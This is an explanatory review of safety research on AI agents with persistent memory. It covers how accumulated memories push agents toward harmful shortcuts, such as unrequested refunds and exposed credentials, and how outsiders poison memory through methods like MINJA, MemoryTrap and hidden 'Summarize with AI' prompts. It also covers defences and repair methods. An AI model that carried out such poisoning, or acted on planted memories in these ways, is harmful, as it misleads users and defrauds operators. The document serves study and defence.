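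The researchers also wrote 40 cases in which past feedback rewarded a poor shortcut. In one, a medical agent's memory contained good ratings for reassuring anxious patients. When a patient said they had been shot, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. A customer service agent learned that refunds earned high ratings and began offering refunds nobody had requested. Several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, but none did so without the memories.

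These 40 cases were designed to make the shortcut tempting, so they don't show how often such histories arise. A simulation of 100 customer conversations showed how such a history might develop. The agent's behaviour was stable at first, then worsened suddenly at the check after round 60, shortly after it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. An operator watching for gradual decline would have had little warning.

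Instructing agents to use memories only "for reference" helped. The coding agent's refusals rose to 66.9%, and harmful choices in the 40 cases fell from an average of 71.8% to 51.4%. Neither rate returned to what it was without memory.

Studies from 2026 support the general finding with newer models, though they use different tests. Of these, *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is closest to ordinary use because its tests involve no attacker. The researchers fed office assistants a long sequence of routine messages and saved a copy of the memory after every 200. They then gave the assistants the same 40 requests with each copy, so any change in behaviour came from the memory rather than from harder requests. They counted a violation only if the agent behaved safely without memory and the unsafe content could be traced to something it had retrieved.

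Violations generally increased as the memory grew. In simulations of a medical practice and a university office, violation rates reached about 30% to 50% with memory designs that searched widely through old material, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% with a design that favoured recent messages. Shuffling the messages changed some of the results but did not remove the trend, so the accumulated content mattered more than its order. These tests used requests chosen because they had caused trouble in a pilot run. With randomly chosen requests, rates were lower but still rose as the memory grew.

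In one example, an agent had processed two authorised emails about severance pay, one offering an employee £15,000 and the other offering a colleague £25,000. It summarised them in its memory as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. Both emails were accurate, but the summary made two individual offers look like a policy.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and a similar agent, SecLaw, on 20 programming workflows. The agent had saved a note describing a workflow that exposed login credentials, and the researchers surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about other work. In all seven combinations of model and software, agents exposed credentials more often as the harmless notes grew longer. The increase was smallest with Claude Opus 4.6 and steepest with Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4's exposure rate levelled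 off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw. No agent pointed out the problem. The extra text seems to have made agents less careful, although extra text hardly affected accuracy on Zhang and colleagues' puzzles.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents save reusable skills from a mixture of malicious and ordinary tasks, then gave them only ordinary tasks in a new session. Harm carried over in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method. Saving skills also made agents more useful in 15 combinations, so a developer who measured only usefulness could easily choose an unsafe method.

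*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents misleading memories and tested what happened when simulated users rewarded risky shortcuts. In tasks involving tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 behaved unsafely in 84% of third-round cases without this feedback and 94% with it. The planted memories caused much of the harm, but the increase with feedback supports the lesson of the refund case, that users can train an agent to behave badly just by rating it.

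### Preferences that affect the wrong task

A true memory can still do damage if the agent applies it where it isn't relevant. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied how personal preferences change the settings an agent chooses when it calls a tool. In one scenario, the agent's memory mentioned that its user liked to skim novels. When the user asked it to merge a large product catalogue, the agent chose a quick check of the data instead of a comprehensive one, and the user would probably see only that the merge had finished.

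Their benchmark has 105 scenarios that pair private habits, such as impatience or thrift, with work in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. For each scenario, they compared an agent with no memories, one with neutral memories and one with memories that showed the habit. They measured the share of important settings that changed from their no-memory value to a worse one, and defined drift as

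Δ = *r*_b − *r*_n

where *r*_b is the rate with the habit memories and *r*_n is the rate with neutral ones. Across eight models, *r*_b ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 and *r*_n from 0.05 to 0.12. The neutral memories show that the content of the memories caused most of the change, because having unrelated personal notes in the context did little by itself.

The high rates come from scenarios that the researchers refined to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Some memories shared words with the tool's settings, such as "quick". When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the drift remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4. Dabas and colleagues describe the benchmark as a worst-case test and say that nobody has measured how often drift happens naturally.

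Real tools have settings of this kind. An automated scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 10% as vulnerable. The researchers then tried to cause drift in copies of 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In one case, memories of a relaxed attitude to risk led the agent to make a private code project public, exposing software covered by health privacy law.

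In an experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, whose internal workings researchers can inspect, the memories changed the model's internal activity in much the same direction as explicit instructions to be hasty or frugal. When the researchers pushed that activity the other way, the model went back to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. The model seems to have treated a fact about the user's private life as an instruction about how to work. Memory software can make this worse, because it often stores a preference without the personal context it came from.

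Neither of the defences tested was enough. A prompt telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories cut its rate of worse settings from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 with neutral memories. A separate model that filtered memories by relevance removed all the harmful ones from the benchmark, where private life and work never overlap. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. A filter strict enough to prevent drift may therefore also remove many useful memories.

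Agents also save users' opinions and apply them in later tasks. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a user who insists in one chat that discarding belongings is never correct and recommends a method for keeping everything. The agent saves this as a preference. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent tells the client to catalogue every item using that method.

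Over 1,600 such tasks with 16 models, agents relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of later chats if they had saved it and 35.6% if they had not. Some of this gap may exist because agents are more likely to save claims they already accept. But when the researchers firmly instructed one model, MiniMax-M3, not to save such claims, its failure rate fell to that of runs in which nothing was saved, which suggests that the notes themselves caused some of the failures. In 38.8% of runs, the agent wrote the claim down with more authority than the user had given it.

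Newer models did much better on this test. With Hermes-Agent, a personal agent similar to OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 failed in 71% of cases and GPT-6-Sol in 15%. Even for the newer models, saving the claim more than doubled the failure rate. The surrounding software also mattered a lot. GLM-5.1 failed in 70% of cases with Hermes-Agent but only 21% with OpenClaw, so an operator could not have predicted its behaviour from a test of the model alone.

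### Evidence from long use

Of these studies, the closest to a long deployment is Al-Tawaha and colleagues' replay of real email from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They found lower rates of memory-related violations than in their simulated offices, but the same upward trend. Their OpenClaw tests used the real software in isolated containers with prepared notes. Neither experiment followed an agent working for live users. Brady's report covers 23 days of live use, but it follows only one agent with one operator, so it can't show how common these problems are.

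Together, the experiments are strong evidence that memory can change behaviour by large amounts, which matters for anyone relying on an old test of the model. They show much less about how often this happens in ordinary use. A person who corrects the agent every day may catch many bad notes before they spread, while a company that leaves an agent to process routine requests may not notice them for months.

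Counting incidents over time would not show whether memory changed an agent's behaviour, because the agent's work changes too. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent, with and without memory, through 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, dated January 2000 to August 2001. Violations accumulated in both versions as the company neared collapse and its email became more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, an operator would have to save copies of the memory at intervals, then give the same requests to an agent with each copy and to an agent with no memory.

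## False memories planted by outsiders, and checks on what is stored

Ordinary work can introduce errors into an agent's memory, but outsiders can also corrupt it on purpose. They usually start with prompt injection, which means putting instructions into a web page, email or document in the hope that a model will follow them. The effect normally ends with the session, because the next session starts without that text. If the agent saves something from the text first, the attack becomes memory poisoning, in which an outsider gets an agent to store false or harmful text that can influence later sessions. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes David Kasabji of the security company Conscia, who explains that an assistant may act on a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation unrelated to the attacker.

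This delay makes the attack hard to spot. When the text arrives, the agent does nothing unusual except save a note. By the time the note causes harm, the context may contain only a short line that looks like the agent's own earlier work, so an operator who investigates may well blame the model.

### Four stages from reading to harm

For the attack to work, the agent has to read the outside content, store something from it as a fact, retrieve that entry in a later session and act on it. Once the agent has read the content, the chance of harm in one later session is

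P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

If each of these three steps had a 50% chance of success, the attack would work one time in eight. An experiment that measures only storage, or only what happens after retrieval, therefore overstates an attack's reliability. But a stored entry can cause harm in many sessions. If it has a 5% chance of doing so in any one session, and the sessions are independent, it has a 79% chance of causing harm at least once in 30 sessions.

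*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, also tracks what happens to an entry after it is stored and before it causes harm. It defines "persistence" as the survival of the original entry and "propagation" as the agent writing the false content into new entries or existing clean ones. The bookkeeping assistant's record of its payment to Halden Paper was propagation, because it repeated the false account number in a new place.

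*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents that save and retrieve memories more readily do better on long tasks but are easier to poison, and that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. One likely reason is that a filter that looks for commands can let a plain statement through. In *Hidden in Memory*, for example, the attacker uses a document, web page or code repository to make an assistant store an invented fact about its user.

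### How well the best-known attack works

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack called MINJA. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions and read the answers, whereas earlier attacks generally required the ability to edit an agent's memory directly. The attacker's questions lead the agent to write records that link one thing to another, such as one patient's number to a different patient's file. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves those records as examples and looks up the wrong person.

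The researchers tested agents for online shopping, hospital records and multiple-choice questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. On average, 98.2% of attempts to store a malicious record succeeded, and the stored records produced the intended wrong reasoning in 76.8% of later attempts.

MINJA requires all users to share one memory. Dong and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that many agents pool records for everyone's benefit, and they add that an attacker could get into a private memory by hijacking an account. But hijacking an account is much harder than asking questions, so the attack is a smaller threat to a personal agent with a single owner.

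The attack also depends on what is already in the memory. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a hospital records agent, first with an empty memory and then with six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient. They also varied how many records the agent retrieved for each question.

| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
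|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The genuine records crowded out the false ones because the agent retrieved the records whose spelling was closest to the question. Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very hard in a real hospital with millions of records. That may be too optimistic, because the agent was protected by genuine records about the same patient. A new patient or supplier has no such records, however large the database is.

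The Llama results show how testing can miss this attack. With three records retrieved, the false entries almost always got into memory but never changed the answer, so a tester would have seen nothing wrong. The attack began to work when the agent retrieved more records. An operator who raised the number of records retrieved could therefore activate entries that had been harmless for months, without changing the model or the memory. These experiments used one pair of patients and one question, with 50 wordings of the attack, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of the effect.

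Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of attack. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly with a clean memory. With a poisoned memory and no defence, their answers shifted towards the attacker's goal in 55% to 67% of cases, so a good score on ordinary tasks did not show that an agent would resist poisoning. False entries that arrived through tools or from other agents did more damage than those that arrived in a user's messages.

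### Attacks that look harmless at every step

In an article republished by Stuff, a University of Regina researcher describes studying 2,614 simulated attacks with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. Each attack was a sequence of interactions with an agent that had memory. The four kinds of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. A backdoor is a memory entry that has no effect until a particular condition occurs. In slow drift, the agent's behaviour changes a little at a time.

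Attacks of these last two kinds could pass tests that judged each step separately, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked worrying at one stage and better at the next before the attack succeeded, so a tester who stopped after the improvement would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Slow drift is hard to catch when a check compares each note only with the one before. Suppose an agent's notes say that it may approve purchases up to $1,000, and each of 24 later updates raises the limit by 3%. Each comparison shows only a small change, but the limit has reached about $2,030. To catch this, the check has to compare the current note with the original.

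According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), the study appeared in IEEE Access. Its attacks were simulated, so they don't show how common real ones are. The report also describes a separate test by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, on an agent built with Amazon's Bedrock service. The testers planted text that altered the agent's summary of a session, and the summary carried their instructions into later sessions. Summarising can therefore add an outsider's instructions to the context as well as remove the owner's.

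### MemoryTrap

Researchers at Cisco found a way to poison Claude Code's memory, an attack that OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* calls MemoryTrap. As Cisco describes it, a user asks Claude Code to set up a software project, and the agent offers to install the packages the project needs. If the user agrees, a script inside a malicious package rewrites the agent's memory files for every project. It also changes the user's settings so that the false text returns in each session, even after a reboot.

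The version Cisco tested loaded the start of these memory files into the system prompt, alongside the agent's basic instructions. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep a secret access key, it recommended putting the key in source code that the whole team would share, and gave no warning. After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50.

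The repair gives the files less authority, but a script can still write to them. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the machine's user, including any script running as that user, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. A good argument for this position is that a malicious script with the user's permissions could also steal files or passwords directly. But with memory, an agent can keep giving bad advice after the user deletes the package. Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, argues in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that companies should govern memory as they govern secrets and identities.

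MemoryTrap would have bypassed any check built into the agent's own tool for saving notes, because the script edited the files directly.

### How much real abuse is known

The best evidence of real-world attempts to plant memories comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding requests behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary but also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind in links in email traffic. They came from 31 real businesses, including health and finance companies and one that sold security products. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons are freely available.

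Microsoft counted attempts, and does not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the text. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot, but it still considers the technique widespread. The count shows that several dozen businesses tried the technique, but not how often it changed a recommendation.

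Criminals have also abused skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new procedures and, like memories, persist. Unit 42 cites Koi Security's disclosure of 341 malicious skills made for OpenClaw. Some skills on the marketplace installed a program that steals data from Mac computers. This is closer to ordinary malware than to a false memory, because the harm came from software that users were tricked into running.

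Most other accounts from 2026, including O'Flaherty's in November, describe warnings and demonstrations by researchers. There seems to be no well-documented public case in which a criminal planted a memory and an agent later moved money or handed over data because of it. Such cases would be hard to recognise, so the lack of documented ones is only weak evidence that they don't happen. Still, the available evidence doesn't support calling memory poisoning a common crime.

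### Checking where a note came from

A slightly harder version of the invoice case is a good test of possible defences. Suppose a thief has taken over Halden Paper's mailbox, so the email about the new bank account comes from the supplier's usual address. The firm has trusted messages from that address for years, and the claim is plausible because suppliers sometimes change banks.

A source label records where an item came from, so the software can limit what the item influences. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* criticised OpenClaw for storing web text, user commands and the output of add-ons in the same way, with no trust levels. OpenClaw's documentation now describes the origin labels covered earlier, so the product has apparently changed. If the software labels all email as untrusted, the Halden note never reaches the long-term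 summary. If the firm, to save work, has marked its suppliers as trusted, the note does reach the summary, because the label correctly identifies the mailbox but doesn't record who was using it.

Strict labels also exclude a lot of useful information, such as a supplier's new delivery days. They exclude more when a model merges notes, because a cautious system has to give the result the lowest trust level of any note used. If 5% of notes are untrusted and each summary draws on 20 notes chosen at random, 64% of summaries will draw on at least one untrusted note.

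Another rule is to store facts but not instructions. This would block a note such as "always pay Halden first", but not "Halden Paper: new bank account ending 4471", which is phrased as a fact. Attackers often want to plant this second kind of entry. Forcepoint, a security company, lists fake trusted web domains and fake support contacts among the things attackers try to make an agent remember. The rule filters entries by phrasing, but the harm depends on how the agent uses them later. Owners would also need another place to keep their own standing instructions.

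### Asking a person

Software can quarantine a doubtful note so that the agent does not use it until a person approves it. This could stop the Halden fraud if the person phones the supplier on a number the firm already had. Someone who only looks at the email will see the right address and probably approve the note. The approval request should show where the claim came from and what the agent might do with it, because a request that only asks "Save this note?" gives the person almost no basis for deciding.

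Requests to confirm stored notes take up the user's attention. Suppose an assistant saves 10,000 notes a year and two of them are false. A filter that flags both false notes and 2% of the genuine ones will produce about 200 requests, only about one in a hundred of which involves a false note. After a few months of harmless requests, many people will approve them without reading, as experienced Claude Code users often do with the agent's actions. If the assistant asks only about changes to payment details, and there are 20 of those a year including the two false ones, one request in ten involves a false note. A bookkeeper is much more likely to keep reading these requests, but this approach does nothing about false notes on other subjects.

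### Keeping memories apart and locking some of them

Giving each user a separate memory removes the shared store that MINJA depends on. However, designers pool memories so that one clinician's agent can learn from another's work, and separate memories would prevent that. They also would not help the small firm, where the same assistant reads the email and pays the invoice for the same owner. Separating memory by task would help there, because the false account number never reaches the part of the assistant that makes payments if that part cannot read notes taken from email. The same restriction would also block a supplier's genuine warning that an invoice was sent twice.

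A read-only store is probably the strongest of these checks for the Halden case. The firm keeps approved bank details in a register that the agent can read but not change, and the payment tool accepts account numbers only from there. The agent may still save a false note, but the note cannot redirect the payment. However, somebody has to enter every genuine change by hand, and the same forged email might fool that person. The read-only restriction also has to be enforced on a separate server or under another user account, since MemoryTrap's script could edit anything the user could.

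### SSGM, a design that combines several checks

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory framework, or SSGM. Software between the agent and its memory checks each write and read. The system also keeps two stores, an editable one that the agent works from and an append-only ledger of raw observations.

The check on writing rejects what the agent wants to add, Δ*M*, whenever it contradicts a set of protected facts, *M*_core. This works on the forged email only if the firm protects both Halden's old account and the rule that each supplier has only one approved account. Without that rule, "Halden has an account ending 4471" doesn't contradict "Halden has an account ending 2086", because a company can have two accounts.

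If it did, the check would reject the forgery, but it would also reject a genuine change of bank. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this, using the example of a user who moves house, and say that telling a legitimate update from a corruption is still an open problem. Another approach compares the reasoning in several memories to find one that doesn't fit the others. This wouldn't help with an account number because, as *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out, memories that consist of bare facts contain no reasoning to compare.

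When the agent reads from memory, the software checks whether the current user may see each item and whether the item is fresh enough. Freshness falls with time according to

*w*(Δτ) = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

where Δτ is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the item, η sets how quickly items fade, and κ sets the shape of the curve. The software drops items for which *w* is below a threshold. Take η = 30 days, κ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5. After five weeks the false Halden note would score 0.31, so the agent would not see it when the invoice arrived. Had the invoice come after two weeks, the note would have scored 0.63 and passed.

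Expiry therefore protects the firm only if the timing happens to be right. Because the clock restarts whenever the agent retrieves an item, a false note that the agent uses every week never expires. A genuine account number for a supplier who invoices every three months would score 0.05 and disappear. The design also requires proof that each item came from a trusted source, but Lam and colleagues' formula for reading includes only access and freshness.

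### Measuring drift against a ledger

To detect gradual corruption, Lam and colleagues compare the memory after *T* updates, *M*_T, with a true reference, *K*_true:

δ = 1 − sim(E(*M*_T), E(*K*_true))

Here E is the list of numbers that similarity search uses to represent a text, and sim is the cosine similarity between two such lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A δ of 0 means no measured drift. Nobody has a complete record of the truth, so the ledger of raw observations stands in for it. The software periodically corrects the working memory against this ledger.

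This method suits drift that happens without an attacker. In one of their examples, "I like mild spicy food" becomes "loves very spicy food" after repeated summaries, and the ledger still has the original sentence. The method works much less well for a planted fact. The forged email is in the ledger as a true record of what the agent received, and the note about account 4471 repeats it accurately, so the measured drift would be close to zero. The correction might restore the missing words "per email of 3 March", which would help a person who looked, but it would also confirm the false number. A measure based on overall meaning may also not detect a few changed digits.

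Lam and colleagues also prove a limit on drift. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total error can reach *T*ε after *T* updates. If the software corrects the memory every *N* updates, the error stays below about *N*ε, plus any error the correction itself leaves behind. With ε = 0.001, the limit after 1,000 updates is 1 without corrections and about 0.05 with a correction every 50 updates. The proof assumes that each correction leaves at most a fixed error, and this assumption most needs testing.

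### Which of these checks have been tested

SSGM exists only as a proposal. Lam and colleagues offer three hypotheses for others to test: that the checks limit drift, that restricting access reduces leaks and attacks between users, and that looking for contradictions slows down writing to memory. They expect the delay to be a real drawback and suggest running some checks in the background. The agent might then act on a bad note before it is checked.

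Sunil and colleagues tested a defence with some of the same parts. It gave each proposed entry a trust score between 0 and 1, stored only entries with high scores, and lowered the scores with age. With GPT-4o-mini as both the agent and its guard, the filter rejected all 23 entries it considered, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 entries, all with the maximum score, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. The same rules failed with both models even though the scoring could use the dataset's correct answers, which a working agent would not have.

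In *MemPoison*'s tests, a defence called memory sanitisation did better. Poisoned memories still shifted the agent's answers in 27% of cases, from 8% at the first of three difficulty levels to 37% at the third, while accuracy with a clean memory stayed at 93%. The filter is worth having if the worst outcome is a poor restaurant recommendation. But a failure rate of about one in four is far too high for an agent that pays invoices, and the firm would do better to rely on the locked register and a telephone call.

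## Tracing and removing a bad memory

Checks on what an agent stores will miss some false notes, so an operator also needs a way to investigate and repair the memory afterwards. Suppose the bookkeeping firm learns in May that its payment to Halden Paper went to a thief. The firm needs to know what information the assistant had when it paid, which piece led it to the wrong account, and where else that piece has spread.

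An ordinary output log, which lists the agent's replies and tool calls, gives only part of these answers. It would show that the assistant paid account 4471 on a certain day, but not which notes the software had loaded. Even a full copy of the prompt wouldn't show which lines led to the payment. The log would probably also omit the summary based on the forged email, because a background job wrote it in a separate run and sent nothing to anyone.

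### Reconstructing what the agent knew

An append-only journal is a better record. The software adds an entry for every change to the memory and never edits or removes old entries. An investigator can reconstruct the memory at any given moment by starting with an empty store and applying the entries in order up to that moment. The software also has to record what it loaded into the context, because an agent reads only a small part of its memory at each step.

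Ding and colleagues describe a memory store called Engram that records both when each fact was true and when the store learned it. Suppose Halden really does change banks on 1 June but doesn't tell the firm until 10 June. A payment to the old account on 5 June goes to the wrong place, but the assistant acted correctly on what it knew. If the journal keeps only one date per fact, an investigator can't tell whether the assistant ignored the change or hadn't yet been told about it.

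Springdrift, a runtime that Brady built and one operator used for 23 days, derives its current state by replaying append-only files. A separate log records every model call, tool call, safety decision and delegation to another agent, and links each one to the request that led to it. The agent ran on 19 of the 23 days and produced 24,035 entries in this log. All the files took up 41 MB, so storage was no obstacle at this scale.

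Brady traces one request from 28 March. It passed the safety check, and the software classified it as complex and sent it to Claude Opus 4.6. Over 56 seconds, the agent made six model calls and five tool calls, two of which wrote to memory. Brady reports that the logs are enough to reconstruct this sequence without access to the running system.

Brady picked his episodes as illustrations, so they aren't a representative sample. Two of them also show how a journal can be inaccurate. In one, the agent noticed that its overall statistics didn't match its records of individual requests, because the software had not completed some log entries properly. In the other, helper agents could ask the main agent questions through the operator's channel, so the software labeled their text as the operator's. Append-only storage would preserve that wrong label indefinitely.

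### Finding the memory that caused an act

A complete list of what the agent read doesn't show what it acted on. The most direct test is to rerun the agent from the same point with one memory changed. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector built on this idea. The paper uses "memory drift" to mean a single false or misleading memory that diverts an agent, not a gradual change.

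In one example, an agent booking a flight retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious by the usual measures, such as unusual wording, but does no harm. Another reads like routine guidance but contains an attacker's payment address, and the agent sends the user's credentials there. Only changing the routine-looking memory prevents the leak.

To measure a memory's effect, the software restores the state just before an action and lets the agent continue twice. One run uses the original memory. The other uses a version from which a language model has removed the suspected harmful part while keeping the rest. The software then checks four things:

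- whether the agent's next action changed
- whether a successful attack no longer succeeded
- whether a policy violation disappeared
- whether a task that had failed now succeeded

It repeats the comparison three times and takes the majority result for each.

These reruns are too slow to do while a user waits, because each retrieved memory needs a separate one. Pan and colleagues therefore used the results to train a smaller model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the four outcomes before the agent acts. A memory's risk score is the highest of its four predicted probabilities. If the score reaches a threshold, another model rewrites the memory before the agent reads it.

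They tested the detector on agents built with Gemma-4-12B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, using three collections of poisoning attacks, one of which was the MINJA attack on hospital records. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna and compares the detector with Claude Opus 5, the best of the general models when given examples. The last two columns show the share of harmful memories each one caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones.

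| Attack collection | Harmful share of retrieved memories | Caught by DriftGuard | Caught by Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 67% | 53% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 73% | 56% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55% | 40% |

Across all three agents, the detector scored a random harmful memory above a random harmless one between 77% and 94% of the time. But harmful memories are rare, so about four out of five of its alarms in MPBench would be false. Out of 1,000 retrieved memories, about 41 would be harmful, and the detector would flag 23 of them along with 96 harmless ones.

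False alarms do fairly little harm if the software only rewords the flagged memory, but an operator who deleted every flagged memory would lose much more. On three further benchmarks, DriftGuard reduced the attack success rate from between 20% and 77% to between 3% and 6%, and the agents also completed more of their tasks. It added 1.5 seconds per task, compared with 6.2 seconds for the next fastest defence tested.

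Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they change only one memory at a time, which is a serious limitation in the invoice case. If the assistant had retrieved both the March note and the summary, changing one would have left the account number in the other. The assistant would have paid the thief in every rerun, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that neither memory mattered. Someone investigating a past payment has time to rerun the agent with several memories changed together, but can do so only if the firm saved the earlier state and has a harmless stand-in for the payment tool.

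### Why deleting one entry is not enough

Most of an agent's memory is text that a model wrote. In one test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Its input also included related older memories, so a detail could pass from a message to a stored fact and then to a summary without the software recording the copying.

The storage software keeps copies too. A deleted database row can stay in a free part of the file, a deleted entry can stay in the search index, and backups keep everything. *Forget the Lineage* also found that version 2.2.1 of mem0, a memory system for agents, writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table.

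*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tested whether a model could still recover information after the software had deleted the original record and confirmed the deletion. The model could still recover the information from text derived from the record. When the software deleted the derived text as well, the model recovered nothing, but the benchmark had a complete list of which text was derived from which source, which it describes as an idealised upper bound. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion to include every later message derived from the deleted content.

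### Repairing the invoice case

To find derived text, the software needs a dependency graph, a record of which items contributed to which others. Here is the graph for the Halden fraud:

```
forged email --> March note --> monthly summary --> payment --> payment record

^               ^
                              other March notes   Halden's invoice
```

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, set out a procedure for repairing memories with such a graph. Let *F* be the set of bad items and *E* the set of arrows. The affected items are everything that the arrows lead to from *F*, including *F* itself:

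*C*(*F*) = Reach(*F*; *E*)

The software takes all of *C*(*F*) out of use before it repairs anything, so the agent can't act on a bad summary in the meantime. It deletes items it can't rebuild from valid material. It recomputes items produced by a fixed procedure, such as a stored calculation, and has a model rewrite summaries and learned procedures from the remaining sources. Each new version must pass checks before the agent can use it.

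The procedure covers memory but not the payment, so the firm would have to extend it:

| Item | Repair | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forged email | Move it out of the agent's reach | The bank or the police may need it as evidence |
| March note | Remove | The email was its only source |
| Monthly summary | Withdraw, then rewrite from the other notes | Most of it is probably sound |
| Search index entries for these texts | Remove, then recompute for the new summary | Old entries could bring the account number back |
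| Payment | Compensate: ask the bank to recover the money, and pay Halden | Nobody can restore the earlier state by editing memory |
| Payment record | Correct | The money did go to account 4471, but Halden is still unpaid |

The firm can't delete everything that came from the email. The payment in the last row did happen, and without a record of it the books wouldn't match the bank statement. The corrected record should mark the payment as fraudulent and the invoice as still open, so that no later summary lists the account number as approved.

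Other sources may also support a stored item. *Stashbird* (2026), a memory system that stores facts as a network, records which conversations support each relation. When a user deletes a conversation, it removes only the relations that no other conversation supports. It also keeps affected summaries out of search until it has rewritten them. If a genuine letter had confirmed something in the forged email, such as Halden's delivery days, that fact would stay in memory.

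The graph would be larger in a busier office. The assistant might have saved a payment procedure with the account number in it, or another agent might have copied the summary into its own memory. The firm could find the other agent's copy only if the two systems recorded the link.

Zhao and colleagues tested six existing memory systems after deletions, corrections and changes to tools, and found that they left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent. MEMOREPAIR left none, but this follows from its design when the graph is complete. Its rebuilding results are more informative. It returned 22% to 45% of the items that looked repairable to use on one benchmark, and 5% to 33% on the other. The rest stayed out of use, so an agent can lose much of its memory in a thorough clean-up.

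The protection weakens quickly when the graph is incomplete. When the researchers removed 1% of the arrows at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and removing 5% left 61.8% in use. One missing arrow can hide everything beyond it. If the firm's background job had not recorded which notes it used, a search starting from the email would have stopped at the March note and missed the summary that caused the damage.

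### Rolling back all of the memory or repairing part of it

A firm without a dependency graph can still restore an agent's whole memory to an earlier state. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a full copy of the memory after every write. The user can pick a version by its number or describe it in ordinary words, such as "go back to before the Paris trip". The software then restores that copy and deletes the later versions.

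Finding the right version from a description is hard. In tests built on two collections of long conversations, ChronoMem chose exactly the right version in 20.5% of cases for LoCoMo and 33.4% for MemoryAgentBench, although the paper's text gives the second figure as 39.4%. A wrong choice can be hard to undo, because a user who goes back too far can't use the same command to return to a version that the software has deleted. Choosing a version by number avoids this problem if the user knows the number.

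Su and colleagues also tested whether an agent would behave as if it had never seen the later part of a conversation. They gave it the whole conversation, asked for a rollback, and then asked questions about the earlier state. With ChronoMem, three small language models scored 31% to 39% on LoCoMo. They scored 19% to 29% when the software searched the memory without restoring an earlier version, and below 3% when it only told them to disregard what came later, without removing the text.

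In the Halden case, the firm would have to return to a version from before 3 March and lose every good note since then. The lost notes would include records of genuine payments, so an assistant that relied on its memory might pay those bills again.

Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* describes software that tries to keep the good memories. It withdraws only the memories derived from the bad source, then reruns the steps that wrote them without the bad input. In one test, an agent had read a malicious file about travel expenses and saved a false instruction to consult a restricted document. It had also saved a harmless fact about a contractor's allowance. The repair withdrew four items and reran two writing steps, which removed the instruction and kept the fact.

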